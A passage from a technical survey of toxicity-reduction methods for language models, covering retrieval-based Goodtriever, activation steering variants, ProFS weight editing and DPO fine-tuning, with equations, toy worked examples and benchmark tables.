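The improvement varies by model family but not clearly by model size. For OPT, Pozzobon and colleagues had to lower $\alpha$ from 2 to 0.5 to get satisfactory results, so the method evidently needs tuning for each new family. The weaker steering probably explains much of OPT's smaller improvement.

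The only human check on the quality of these texts was the researchers' own inspection of samples. This matters because *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that kNN-LM and similar methods can lower perplexity and still make a model's writing worse. Goodtriever combines its stores with the model differently, so the finding may not carry over. Three of its six published continuations on GPT-2 Large introduce a "director" of something, twice as the source of a bland quotation. Six samples are too few to establish a pattern, but a model could well learn to avoid abuse by writing bland, official-sounding text.

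### Editing the stores

A developer can change what Goodtriever treats as toxic by adding, correcting or deleting entries in its stores, without training any language model. If the toxic store contains friendly remarks in a dialect that annotators misread as insults, the developer can delete them, and they stop affecting the output. In DExperts, the influence of the same remarks is spread across the anti-expert's weights, and the reliable way to remove it is to retrain the anti-expert without them. Editable stores also make misuse easy, as Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge, because swapping the two stores would steer the model towards toxic text.

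The labels can also be automatic. EMT was 0.18 with two small stores of Jigsaw comments labelled by Perspective, and 0.22 with human-labelled stores of about the same size. However, Perspective also scored the output, so its labels naturally match the measure of toxicity used in the evaluation. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that automatic labels are better.

Pozzobon and colleagues tested how well Goodtriever adapts when new kinds of toxicity arrive one after another, a setting they call continual toxicity mitigation. They grouped toxic comments by topic and chose five domains, with between 1,284 and 2,389 comments each: politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians. They added one domain at a time to the toxic store and left the non-toxic store unchanged. For comparison, they trained two versions of DExperts. In one, they trained the anti-expert from scratch at each step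 on all the domains so far, and in the other, they continued training the existing anti-expert on the newest domain alone.

The table gives the EMT on toxic prompts from each domain after all five had arrived:

| Method | Politics | Muslims | Race | LGBTQ | Christians | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| DExperts, newest domain only | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
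| Goodtriever | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| DExperts, all domains | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The version trained only on the newest domain didn't improve as domains arrived. Pozzobon and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. This can't happen to Goodtriever, because old entries stay in the store. Goodtriever came close to the version trained on everything, and nearly all of the remaining gap is in the politics and Christians domains.

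The experiment was run because abusive language changes over time. But all five domains come from the same collection of comments, so the experiment tests new targets of abuse more than new vocabulary.

### Nine languages

In *From One to Many*, the same four researchers (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) then tested both methods beyond English, using the 1.3-billion-parameter version of mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages. They tested six languages with plentiful training text (English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian) and three with less (Arabic, Hindi and Korean). The prompts were 600 template sentences about people of various groups, such as "I'm currently an upper-class man", machine-translated from English.

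Perspective's scores are not comparable between languages. It gave "I say I like women, but I don't" a score of 0.31 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore compared the treated and untreated models within each language and reported the percentage by which EMT fell.

Goodtriever reduced EMT by 38% and DExperts reduced it by 28% when they used comments originally written in each of the six well-resourced languages. The reductions were larger, at 44% and 32%, when they used English comments machine-translated into the other languages, although the translated collections were smaller.

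That result is odd, because translation tends to soften abuse. When the researchers translated 1,000 toxic English comments, the average toxicity score fell in every language except Portuguese. They suggest that translated comments may suit Perspective better because much of its multilingual training data was translated from English. If so, part of the advantage comes from the scorer. Alternatively, the two sets of comments may have differed in how toxic they were. Either way, translation seems good enough to use where no labelled comments exist.

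The choice of comments mattered more for Arabic, Hindi and Korean than for the well-resourced languages. When every language received translations of the same English comments, Goodtriever reduced EMT in those three languages by 31% and DExperts by only 12%. When each language received translations of different comments, DExperts' reduction rose to 43%. In the well-resourced languages, the same change raised DExperts' reduction slightly, from 36% to 38%, and lowered Goodtriever's from 43% to 38%.

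Pozzobon and colleagues attribute this to how the methods store what they learn. Fine-tuning changes weights that all the languages share, so an insult that appears only in the Russian data can also help in Korean, and different comments for each language give DExperts more variety to learn from. Goodtriever only looks up entries, so it doesn't share information between languages in this way. This explains why DExperts gained, but not fully why Goodtriever got worse, since its stores contained just as many comments as before. The result also qualifies their general conclusion that retrieval works better than fine-tuning, because when each method used the data that suited it better, DExperts outperformed Goodtriever in the three harder languages.

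To measure transfer, they added six languages one at a time and recorded the total fall in EMT across the other five. With English first, DExperts gained 0.28 from English and almost nothing from the later languages, and Goodtriever gained 0.09. They conclude that DExperts transfers better between languages. But when French came first, the gains over all six steps totaled 0.59 for DExperts and 0.62 for Goodtriever, so the conclusion depends on the order. Changing the order shifted EMT by an average of 0.10 per language for DExperts and 0.03 for Goodtriever. The DExperts shift is larger than most of the differences between the two methods, so I would want to see several more orders before ranking them on transfer.

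In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) questioned whether other languages need their own data. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to fine-tune the same mGPT on pairs of toxic and non-toxic English continuations. DPO raises the probability of the non-toxic continuation in each pair relative to the toxic one. On toxic prompts in 17 languages, EMT fell from 0.502 to 0.157. This relative drop is larger than Goodtriever's, but it was measured on different prompts, and DPO requires changing the model itself. Hindi and Korean were among the three languages that improved least. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) urges caution about relying on such transfer, and Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual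 Language Models*, call the transfer of safety between languages unreliable.

### Retrieval since Goodtriever

Goodtriever seems to have had no direct successor in 2025 or 2026. It is the only work on retrieval-based detoxification that Dan and colleagues cite in their June 2026 survey. They describe retrieval as a way to base rewrites on policy examples or safe templates, but Goodtriever doesn't rewrite text. Their description is closer to *RAG Meets Detox* (Řehulka and Šuppa, 2024), which added retrieval to the prompts of open models that rewrite toxic sentences.

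The largest model in either Goodtriever study was the 13-billion-parameter mGPT, whose EMT fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Both studies tested only base models, so it is unclear how much Goodtriever would help a chat model that already avoids most open abuse.

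## Steering internal activations with contrastive examples

DExperts and Goodtriever adjust a model's token scores after the model has computed them. Activation steering intervenes earlier, by shifting the activations inside the model. PPLM also shifts activations, but it uses a classifier to compute a new shift for every token. Basic activation steering computes the shift once, from toxic and non-toxic examples, and then reuses it.

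### The mean-difference vector

The basic recipe has three steps:

1. The developer runs toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer.
2. The software averages the activations of each group and subtracts the toxic average from the non-toxic one. The result is the steering vector.
3. During generation, the software multiplies the vector by a strength and adds it to the activations at that layer, for every token.

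If $a(x)$ stands for the activations of text $x$, the vector $v$ and the shifted activations $a'$ are

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{\text{clean}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(x_j^{\text{toxic}}), \qquad a' = a + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength.

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two toxic texts have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two non-toxic texts have (0, 2) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so the steering vector is (−3, 1). At a strength of 1, a text at (4, 2) moves to (1, 3), the non-toxic average. At a strength of 3, it moves to (−5, 5), far from all four texts. A harmless text at (1, 3) also moves, to (−2, 4) at a strength of 1, although it needed no correction.

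If the examples are matched pairs, averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages, so the result doesn't depend on which examples are paired. Matching still helps because the two sentences in a pair share a subject, which cancels in the subtraction. If all the toxic examples were about football and all the others about cooking, the vector would also steer the model away from football.

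### When the shift is too strong

A model's later layers learned to process activations within a certain range. If steering pushes activations outside that range, the model can produce nonsense, which still scores as non-toxic.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) show how severe this problem can be in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. They tested Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a form of mean-difference steering, with vectors computed from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw comments. They applied the vectors at every layer with a strength of 1, had each model complete 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted the outputs that an open classifier flagged as toxic. They measured perplexity on 20,000 fixed Wikipedia sentences, so it reflects how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text, not how fluent its own output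 is.

| Model | Toxic outputs, untreated → CAA | Perplexity, untreated → CAA | MMLU accuracy, untreated → CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% → 1.15% | 13.7 → 19.3 | 61.0% → 37.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.00% → 0.80% | 14.8 → 23.5 | 53.0% → 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% → 0.07% | 8.5 → over 1,000 | 48.3% → 23.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% → 1.20% | 10.7 → 12.8 | 74.3% → 48.6% |

DeepSeek-7B's toxicity was only 0.07%, but the model could no longer predict English and scored slightly below random guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore reject the CAA results as invalid, noting that random sentences are also non-toxic.

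When they steered only the middle layer, the models stayed intact, but toxicity barely changed and even rose slightly in three of the four.

Testing CAA at a fixed strength understates how well it can work when tuned for each model. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues tried many strengths and kept the best one that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. They also steered a different part of each layer. Within these limits, plain CAA cut Gemma 2 2B's toxic outputs from 18.5% to 4.5% on a set of more provocative prompts.

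### Matching the spread as well as the average

A fixed shift can match the averages of two groups but not their spread. Suppose one activation has the values 2 and 6 on two toxic texts, and 1 and 3 on two non-toxic ones. The averages are 4 and 2, so mean-difference steering subtracts 2, which turns the toxic values into 0 and 4. Halving the original toxic values instead would give 1 and 3, the same as the non-toxic values.

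LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), Rodríguez and colleagues' method, replaces each activation $z$ with $\omega z + b$, learning a separate scale $\omega$ and shift $b$ for every activation at every steered layer. During training, it sorts the steered activations from toxic sentences and the unsteered activations from non-toxic sentences, each from lowest to highest, then penalises the squared difference between values of the same rank. This penalty is a form of the Wasserstein distance, and it requires only a group of toxic sentences and a group of non-toxic ones, which don't have to be paired.

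LinEAS also trains all the layers together. A shift in layer 5 changes what layer 6 receives, so methods that fit each layer separately can correct the same thing twice.

The table shows the results with the same 64 comments. TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity) is a harder set of 2,546 prompts.

| Model | Toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic outputs on TET | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
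| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% → 1.07% | 23.1% → 12.7% | 13.7 → 14.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.00% → 0.73% | 13.4% → 4.0% | 14.8 → 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% → 2.30% | 18.6% → 12.1% | 8.5 → 8.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% → 1.88% | 25.2% → 15.4% | 10.7 → 10.8 |

MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model. Asking the models to continue the text in a non-toxic way did much worse, and on RealToxicityPrompts it increased the share of toxic outputs in three of the four models.

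Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that LinEAS is often on a par with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which is much more resource-intensive and rewards the model using the same classifier as the test. This is fair for RealToxicityPrompts. On TET, the fine-tuned models produced fewer toxic outputs in all four cases (for Qwen-7B, 6.6% against 15.4% with LinEAS), though training on the test's classifier gave them a considerable advantage. LinEAS clearly improved on Lin-AcT, an earlier method that also learns scales and shifts but fits the layers separately, only for Gemma 2 2B, where TET toxicity was 4.0% with LinEAS and 7.8% with Lin-AcT. On DeepSeek-7B, Lin-AcT did slightly better.

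Rodríguez and colleagues added a penalty that pushes $\omega$ towards 1 and $b$ towards 0, the values that leave an activation unchanged. On Qwen-7B, this let them stop steering about 99% of the activations they had been changing. Toxicity stayed roughly the same, and perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved.

### Choosing which attention heads to steer

Another way to limit the damage is to steer only certain attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about a thousand of them. DeStein, for example, computes its steering vectors from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and weights each head separately, so it steers some heads more than others.

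Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, leave most heads alone and steer a small number, 36 in Llama-3-8B. For each selected head $h$, they compute the mean difference $v_h$ and shift the head's activations $a_h$ to

$$a_h' = a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,v_h$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and $\sigma_h$ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. Heads whose activations vary more therefore get a larger shift.

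An older method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), uses the same formula but picks the heads whose activations best predict whether a text is toxic. However, a head can predict toxicity without contributing to it, for instance because it responds to a topic that often attracts abuse. Wang and colleagues try to estimate the probability that the text would be toxic with a certain feature of the head and non-toxic without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so they approximate this probability with a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and a summary of what all the heads have in common, such as the text's topic and style. The heads with the most influence of their own rank highest. Wang and colleagues don't claim that this fully establishes cause and effect.

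They tested both methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the paired examples, they used ParaDetox and their own ParaTox, in which another model had paraphrased sentences from ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. These are the average toxicity scores for Llama-3-8B, according to the classifier Detoxify:

| Source of the examples | Untreated | ITI | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
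| ImplicitHate | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |

CausalDetox had the lower score in all twelve combinations of model and data, but only by 0.01 to 0.05, and several of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit evidently comes from steering itself, and choosing better heads adds a modest gain. A small human check had similar results. Two annotators rated 60 outputs from each version of Llama-3-8B, and the average toxic share was 24.0% untreated, 20.3% with ITI and 18.4% with CausalDetox. The difference between ITI and CausalDetox is about one output in 60.

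Wang and colleagues also tried higher steering strengths and saw the DeepSeek-7B problem again. They measured perplexity on the steered output itself and had GPT-4o mini rate fluency on a three-point scale.

| Model and number of heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
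| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Toxicity came close to zero only where fluency collapsed. The safe steering strength also depends on the model. Llama-3-8B worked well with a strength of 5 on 72 heads, but Mistral-7B failed at the same strength on just 18.

Using a single vector treats all toxic text as if it differed from harmless text in the same way, but a threat and a sexist joke may have little in common. Wang and colleagues therefore tried building a new vector for each input. The software finds the stored pairs most similar to the input, averages the differences within those pairs, giving the closest ones more weight, and mixes in the global vector at a quarter of the total.

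On ToxiGen, this local vector, built from 256 similar pairs, lowered Llama-3-8B's toxicity to 0.173, compared with 0.183 for the global one, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. With only 64 pairs, toxicity was 0.236 and perplexity 15.9, both worse than with the global vector. An average over a few dozen pairs is probably too noisy, while a large neighbourhood loses much of the specificity that a local vector is meant to provide. Searching for similar pairs also takes time, so the case for the local vector is rather weak.

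### Steering more strongly when the text is toxic

The shift of the harmless text from (1, 3) to (−2, 4) in the earlier example was pure damage. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues introduced in December 2025, avoids most of this damage by adjusting the strength to each token. At every steered layer, a small classifier estimates from the activations how likely the text is to be toxic. If $T(a)$ is the result of an existing steering method and $h(a)$ is the estimate, between 0 and 1, DSAS uses

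$$a' = (1-h(a))\,a + h(a)\,T(a)$$

When $h$ is 0.05, the activations move a twentieth of the way. The classifier needs 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Their individual words aren't labelled, so it learns from the average activations of each sentence.

DSAS can be added to almost any steering method. The table shows the share of toxic outputs on TET. Each method's strength was tuned under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

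| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, and by more than half in three of them. This is good evidence against steering every token equally. However, the limits apply to Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions, which are harmless, so DSAS changes their activations little. The figures therefore don't measure the quality of text that DSAS steers at full strength.

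A demonstration with bananas in place of toxic content suggests that steered text can be quite bad. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and gave it two prompts. The harmless prompt began a story about an old man in a forest. With plain CAA, the model started writing about computer code, but with DSAS added, it continued the story. The other prompt was about a monkey eating bananas. With CAA and DSAS, the model avoided mentioning bananas but wrote "He lives in the file" and a string of fragments.

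### Steering only some of the tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, found that a model doesn't need steering at every token, and that the steered tokens can be chosen at random. Their method shifts each token's activations at the usual strength with probability $p$, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

They derived the shift from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few features out of tens of thousands. They compared 300 highly toxic prompts with 300 mild ones, took the ten features whose average activity rose most in the toxic group, and combined their directions into one vector. The method still uses a mean difference, but only over these ten features.

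On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. In one published example, the unsteered model ended an imitation chat log with a swearword and "depressed". Steering either all or half of the tokens changed the ending to "im so tired of this".

For Gemma 2 2B, Eshraghi and colleagues give the average drop in toxicity score at several probabilities:

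| Probability of steering a token | Drop in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 |

Steering 10% of the tokens gave nearly half the benefit of steering 90%. One likely reason is that each new token depends on the text before it, so harmless text tends to lead to more harmless text. Perplexity and repetition, however, rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, up to 100%.

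The position of the steered tokens matters too. Eshraghi and colleagues reduced toxicity by 0.230 when they steered only a block at the beginning (27% of the tokens), compared with 0.193 when they steered 29% at random.

They kept the strength fixed in these tests, so it isn't clear that sparse steering is better than steering every token more gently. In their results, the best strength rose as they steered fewer tokens, which suggests that steering fewer tokens and steering more gently are partly interchangeable. Some of the fluency also came from other safeguards, which restored the original length of each shifted activation vector, capped how far it could move and penalised repetition. On a subset of the Gemma test, these safeguards lowered perplexity from about 82 to about 30.

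A follow-up by the same group, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), replaces the coin flip with a choice based on the text. Its simpler method measures how far each token's activations point in the non-toxic direction and steers those that score lowest, up to a fixed share of all tokens. The other method, CLABS, also takes account of the recent past. It sets the probability of steering token $t$ to

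$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is how far the current token falls short of the desired score, $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of the recent shortfalls, and the other symbols are settings.

With $p_0 = 0.3$, $\kappa_p = 0.2$ and $\kappa_i = 0.3$, suppose the current token falls short by 1. The probability of steering is 0.53 if the preceding text was fine and the running average is only 0.1, but 0.80 if the text has been falling short by 1 for some time. Steering is therefore less likely after a single harsh word than in a passage that is steadily becoming abusive.

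Eshraghi and colleagues report that, when the same share of tokens was steered, these two methods changed the models' behaviour more and preserved fluency better than the other selection rules they tried. The advantage was largest when only a few tokens could be steered, which makes sense because a random choice then wastes more of the allowance. Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that CLABS won't oscillate out of control, but the proof assumes that activations respond linearly to steering.

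### SASA: measuring activations without changing them

The difference between toxic and non-toxic activations can also serve purely as a detector. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), the method whose toxicity scores on Llama-2 fell sharply when it was combined with a word ban. SASA checks whether each candidate token would move the text toward toxic or non-toxic activations, then adjusts the token's probability without changing the activations themselves.

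To learn the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text, Ko and colleagues ran about two million labelled Jigsaw comments through the model. They counted a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity label was exactly zero, which left 1.4 million non-toxic and 600,000 toxic comments. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations of the non-toxic and toxic comments, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within the groups, the boundary is a flat surface through the midpoint $b$ between the averages, at right angles to $w$:

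$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

Without $\Sigma$, $w$ would be half the mean-difference vector. Including $\Sigma$ gives less weight to directions in which the comments as a whole vary a lot.

For each candidate token, the software computes the activations that the text would have with that token added and measures their distance from the boundary:

$$m = \frac{w^\top (a-b)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

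A positive distance means the text would be on the non-toxic side. A softmax turns the candidate tokens' distances into shares that add up to 1. SASA multiplies each share by a strength $\beta$ and adds the result to that token's logit.

The averages from the first example, (1, 3) and (4, 2), have their midpoint at (2.5, 2.5). Suppose "The neighbours said he was" can continue only with "quiet", which would take the text to (1.5, 2.5), or "stupid", which would take it to (3, 2). With $\Sigma$ left out, their distances are 0.95 and −0.63, which the softmax turns into shares of 0.83 and 0.17. With logits of 2 and 1 and $\beta = 2$, the probability of "stupid" falls from 0.27 to 0.09.

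In one example reported by Ko and colleagues, the prompt was an angry message that broke off at "I wish you". Llama-2 gave "die" a probability of 0.03 as the next word, and SASA reduced it to 0.003.

Ko and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal in the sense that it best balances high shares against closeness to the model's original probabilities. The proof does not show whether the boundary is in the right place. RAD, a rival method that relies on a separate scoring model, uses the same rule.

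On the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, SASA with $\beta = 500$ gave these results. RAD's figures are for the same strength.

| Model and method | EMT | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untreated | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| Llama-2-7B, RAD | 0.481 | 0.499 | 7.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, SASA | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untreated | 0.727 | 0.892 | not given |
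| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SASA | 0.234 | 0.171 | not given |

SASA worked better on the instruction-tuned model. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a model separates toxic from harmless text more clearly in its activations. The model may also give SASA more harmless candidates to choose from.

On non-toxic prompts, SASA reduced GPT-2 Large's EMT from 0.327 to 0.083, while DExperts is listed at 0.201. Their perplexities, which measure fluency, can't be compared directly (12.1 for SASA and 32.4 for DExperts) because Ko and colleagues took the DExperts figures from earlier work. Untreated GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25.5 in that work and 6.6 in their own test. Relative to the untreated model in the same test, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%. SASA raised it by 83% at full strength, and by 53% at the setting where its EMT was closest to that of DExperts. On GPT-2, DExperts may therefore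 reduce fluency less for the same reduction in toxicity.

GPT-2 Large took 2.9 hours to complete a test with SASA and 2.1 hours without it, because SASA has to evaluate every plausible candidate token at each step. On Llama-2-7B, SASA increased the time only from 2.9 to 3.1 hours.

### ProFS: removing the toxic directions from the weights

A developer can also make the correction permanent by editing the model's weights. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) do this with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. ProFS starts from the same kind of contrast, but it edits the weights once, before inference. The edited model then generates text normally, with no extra computation.

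Uppaal and colleagues used pairs in which the non-toxic text came from Wikipedia and the toxic counterpart from PPLM, run so as to produce abuse. At each of the upper layers, ProFS works as follows:

1. It subtracts the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones, pair by pair.
2. It removes the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic activation.
3. It finds the few directions that account for most of what remains, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. These directions span the toxic subspace.
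4. It changes some of the layer's weights so that their output no longer has any component in this subspace.

The last step replaces the weights $W$ with $(I-P)W$, where $P$ is the matrix that picks out the toxic component of a vector and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose outputs have two coordinates and the toxic subspace is the first. ProFS then changes an output of (3, 2) to (0, 2) and leaves an output of (0, 2) unchanged. A steering vector would move both by the same amount. ProFS adapts to the text without a gate, but it also removes anything harmless that lies in the same directions.

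Uppaal and colleagues interpreted each direction by looking up the tokens closest to it. In GPT-2 Medium, the strongest direction matched swearwords, and the next matched words such as "damn", "stupid" and "kinda". The directions after that matched harmless topics such as nations and globalisation, so the researchers removed only the first two for this model.

The average non-toxic activation, which step 2 protects, corresponds to commas, "the", "and" and other very common tokens. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity on the challenging prompts fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the full method. But perplexity tripled to 94.9, and the model began to produce gibberish.

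With step 2 included, ProFS lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO, with four times as many pairs, lowered toxicity only to 36.4% but left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.9. DExperts reached 13.9% toxicity in the same comparison, though Uppaal and colleagues rate it poor for fluency and slower to run.

ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic texts of a pair reverses the sign of their difference, but the difference stays on the same line, so the pair still indicates the same subspace. The swap does slightly affect the average in step 2. ProFS performed about equally well with half of the labels reversed, whereas DPO got worse because it then trains the model to prefer the toxic text in those pairs.

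Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS is close to a denoised version of a single DPO training step. In a simplified model with one layer of weights, the first DPO step, like ProFS, depends on differences between the activations of toxic and non-toxic texts. Each difference contains some toxicity and a lot of noise, such as the sentence's topic. DPO needs many pairs to average out the noise, while ProFS uses singular value decomposition to extract the shared directions directly.

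In a test on GPT-2, the weight changes from the first DPO step overlapped with the toxic subspace far more than random changes would. The overlap was stronger in later layers and grew with the number of pairs, as expected from the derivation. But the derivation covers only the first step in a much simpler network, while full DPO training takes many steps in a network with many layers.

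## Fine-tuning on the collected pairs

SRD's loop has to check and rewrite text every time the model is used. Fine-tuning moves this work into a single round of data collection. Zhang and colleagues run the loop on a large set of prompts and train the same model on the stored pairs. The tuned model then generates text at normal speed, without a list, checks or rewrites. With the invented figures used earlier, it uses 1 unit of compute per word instead of 1.4.

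Training may also reduce toxicity that the loop misses, because it changes the model's probabilities for all text. A model trained not to call a group "lazy" may also write fewer hostile sentences that contain no listed word. But if the tuned model still writes something toxic, nothing blocks that output.

### The DPO loss

SRD trains with DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, people choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

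DPO needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for text $y$ after prompt $x$, the best model under the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

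$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible text. But in the usual model of human choices, the probability of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both texts follow the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log R(y_w) - \beta \log R(y_l)\big), \qquad R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

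- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the preferred text, which in SRD is the rewrite.
- $y_l$ is the rejected text, here the toxic original.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before training.
- $R(y)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for text $y$, so it shows how much likelier training has made that text.
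- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability.

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss already includes the penalty through the reference model, so no separate term is necessary.

Suppose the two models give the texts in a pair these made-up probabilities. Real ones would be far smaller, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities.

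| Text | Reference model | Model in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2 |
| Toxic original | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.25) = 0.208. The sigmoid of that is 0.552, and the loss is 0.595. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693 for every pair, so training has reduced the loss on this pair.

The toxic original is still more likely than the rewrite in this example. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model and doesn't require the rewrite to become more likely than the original. The loss would be the same if the rewrite had become half as likely and the original a sixteenth as likely, since 0.5/0.0625 and 2/0.25 both equal 8. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making both texts less likely, and the model may then write something that resembles neither.

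Each pair influences the model's weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(\cdot)$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.448 here, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

SRD uses the model's own "Yes" to the toxicity check to determine which text is better, whereas ordinary DPO usually relies on human judgments. The loop's mistakes therefore become training data. If the model wrongly flags an argument against prejudice, it learns to avoid that argument.

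### Results on ToxiGen prompts

Zhang and colleagues selected 24,000 ToxiGen prompts, used 20,000 to collect pairs with a 50-word list, and kept 4,000 for testing. They compared SRD with training on two existing collections.

*ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) collected polite versions of more than 10,000 toxic English sentences. Crowdworkers wrote these versions, and a further round of crowdsourcing checked whether they kept the content. *DetoxLLM* (2024) used pairs that ChatGPT helped to generate from text on several online platforms. No one inspected these pairs directly, and *DetoxLLM* acknowledges that some may be poor.

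These are the toxic ratios on the 4,000 test prompts:

| Model | Untreated | Tuned on ParaDetox | Tuned on DetoxLLM | Tuned on SRD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
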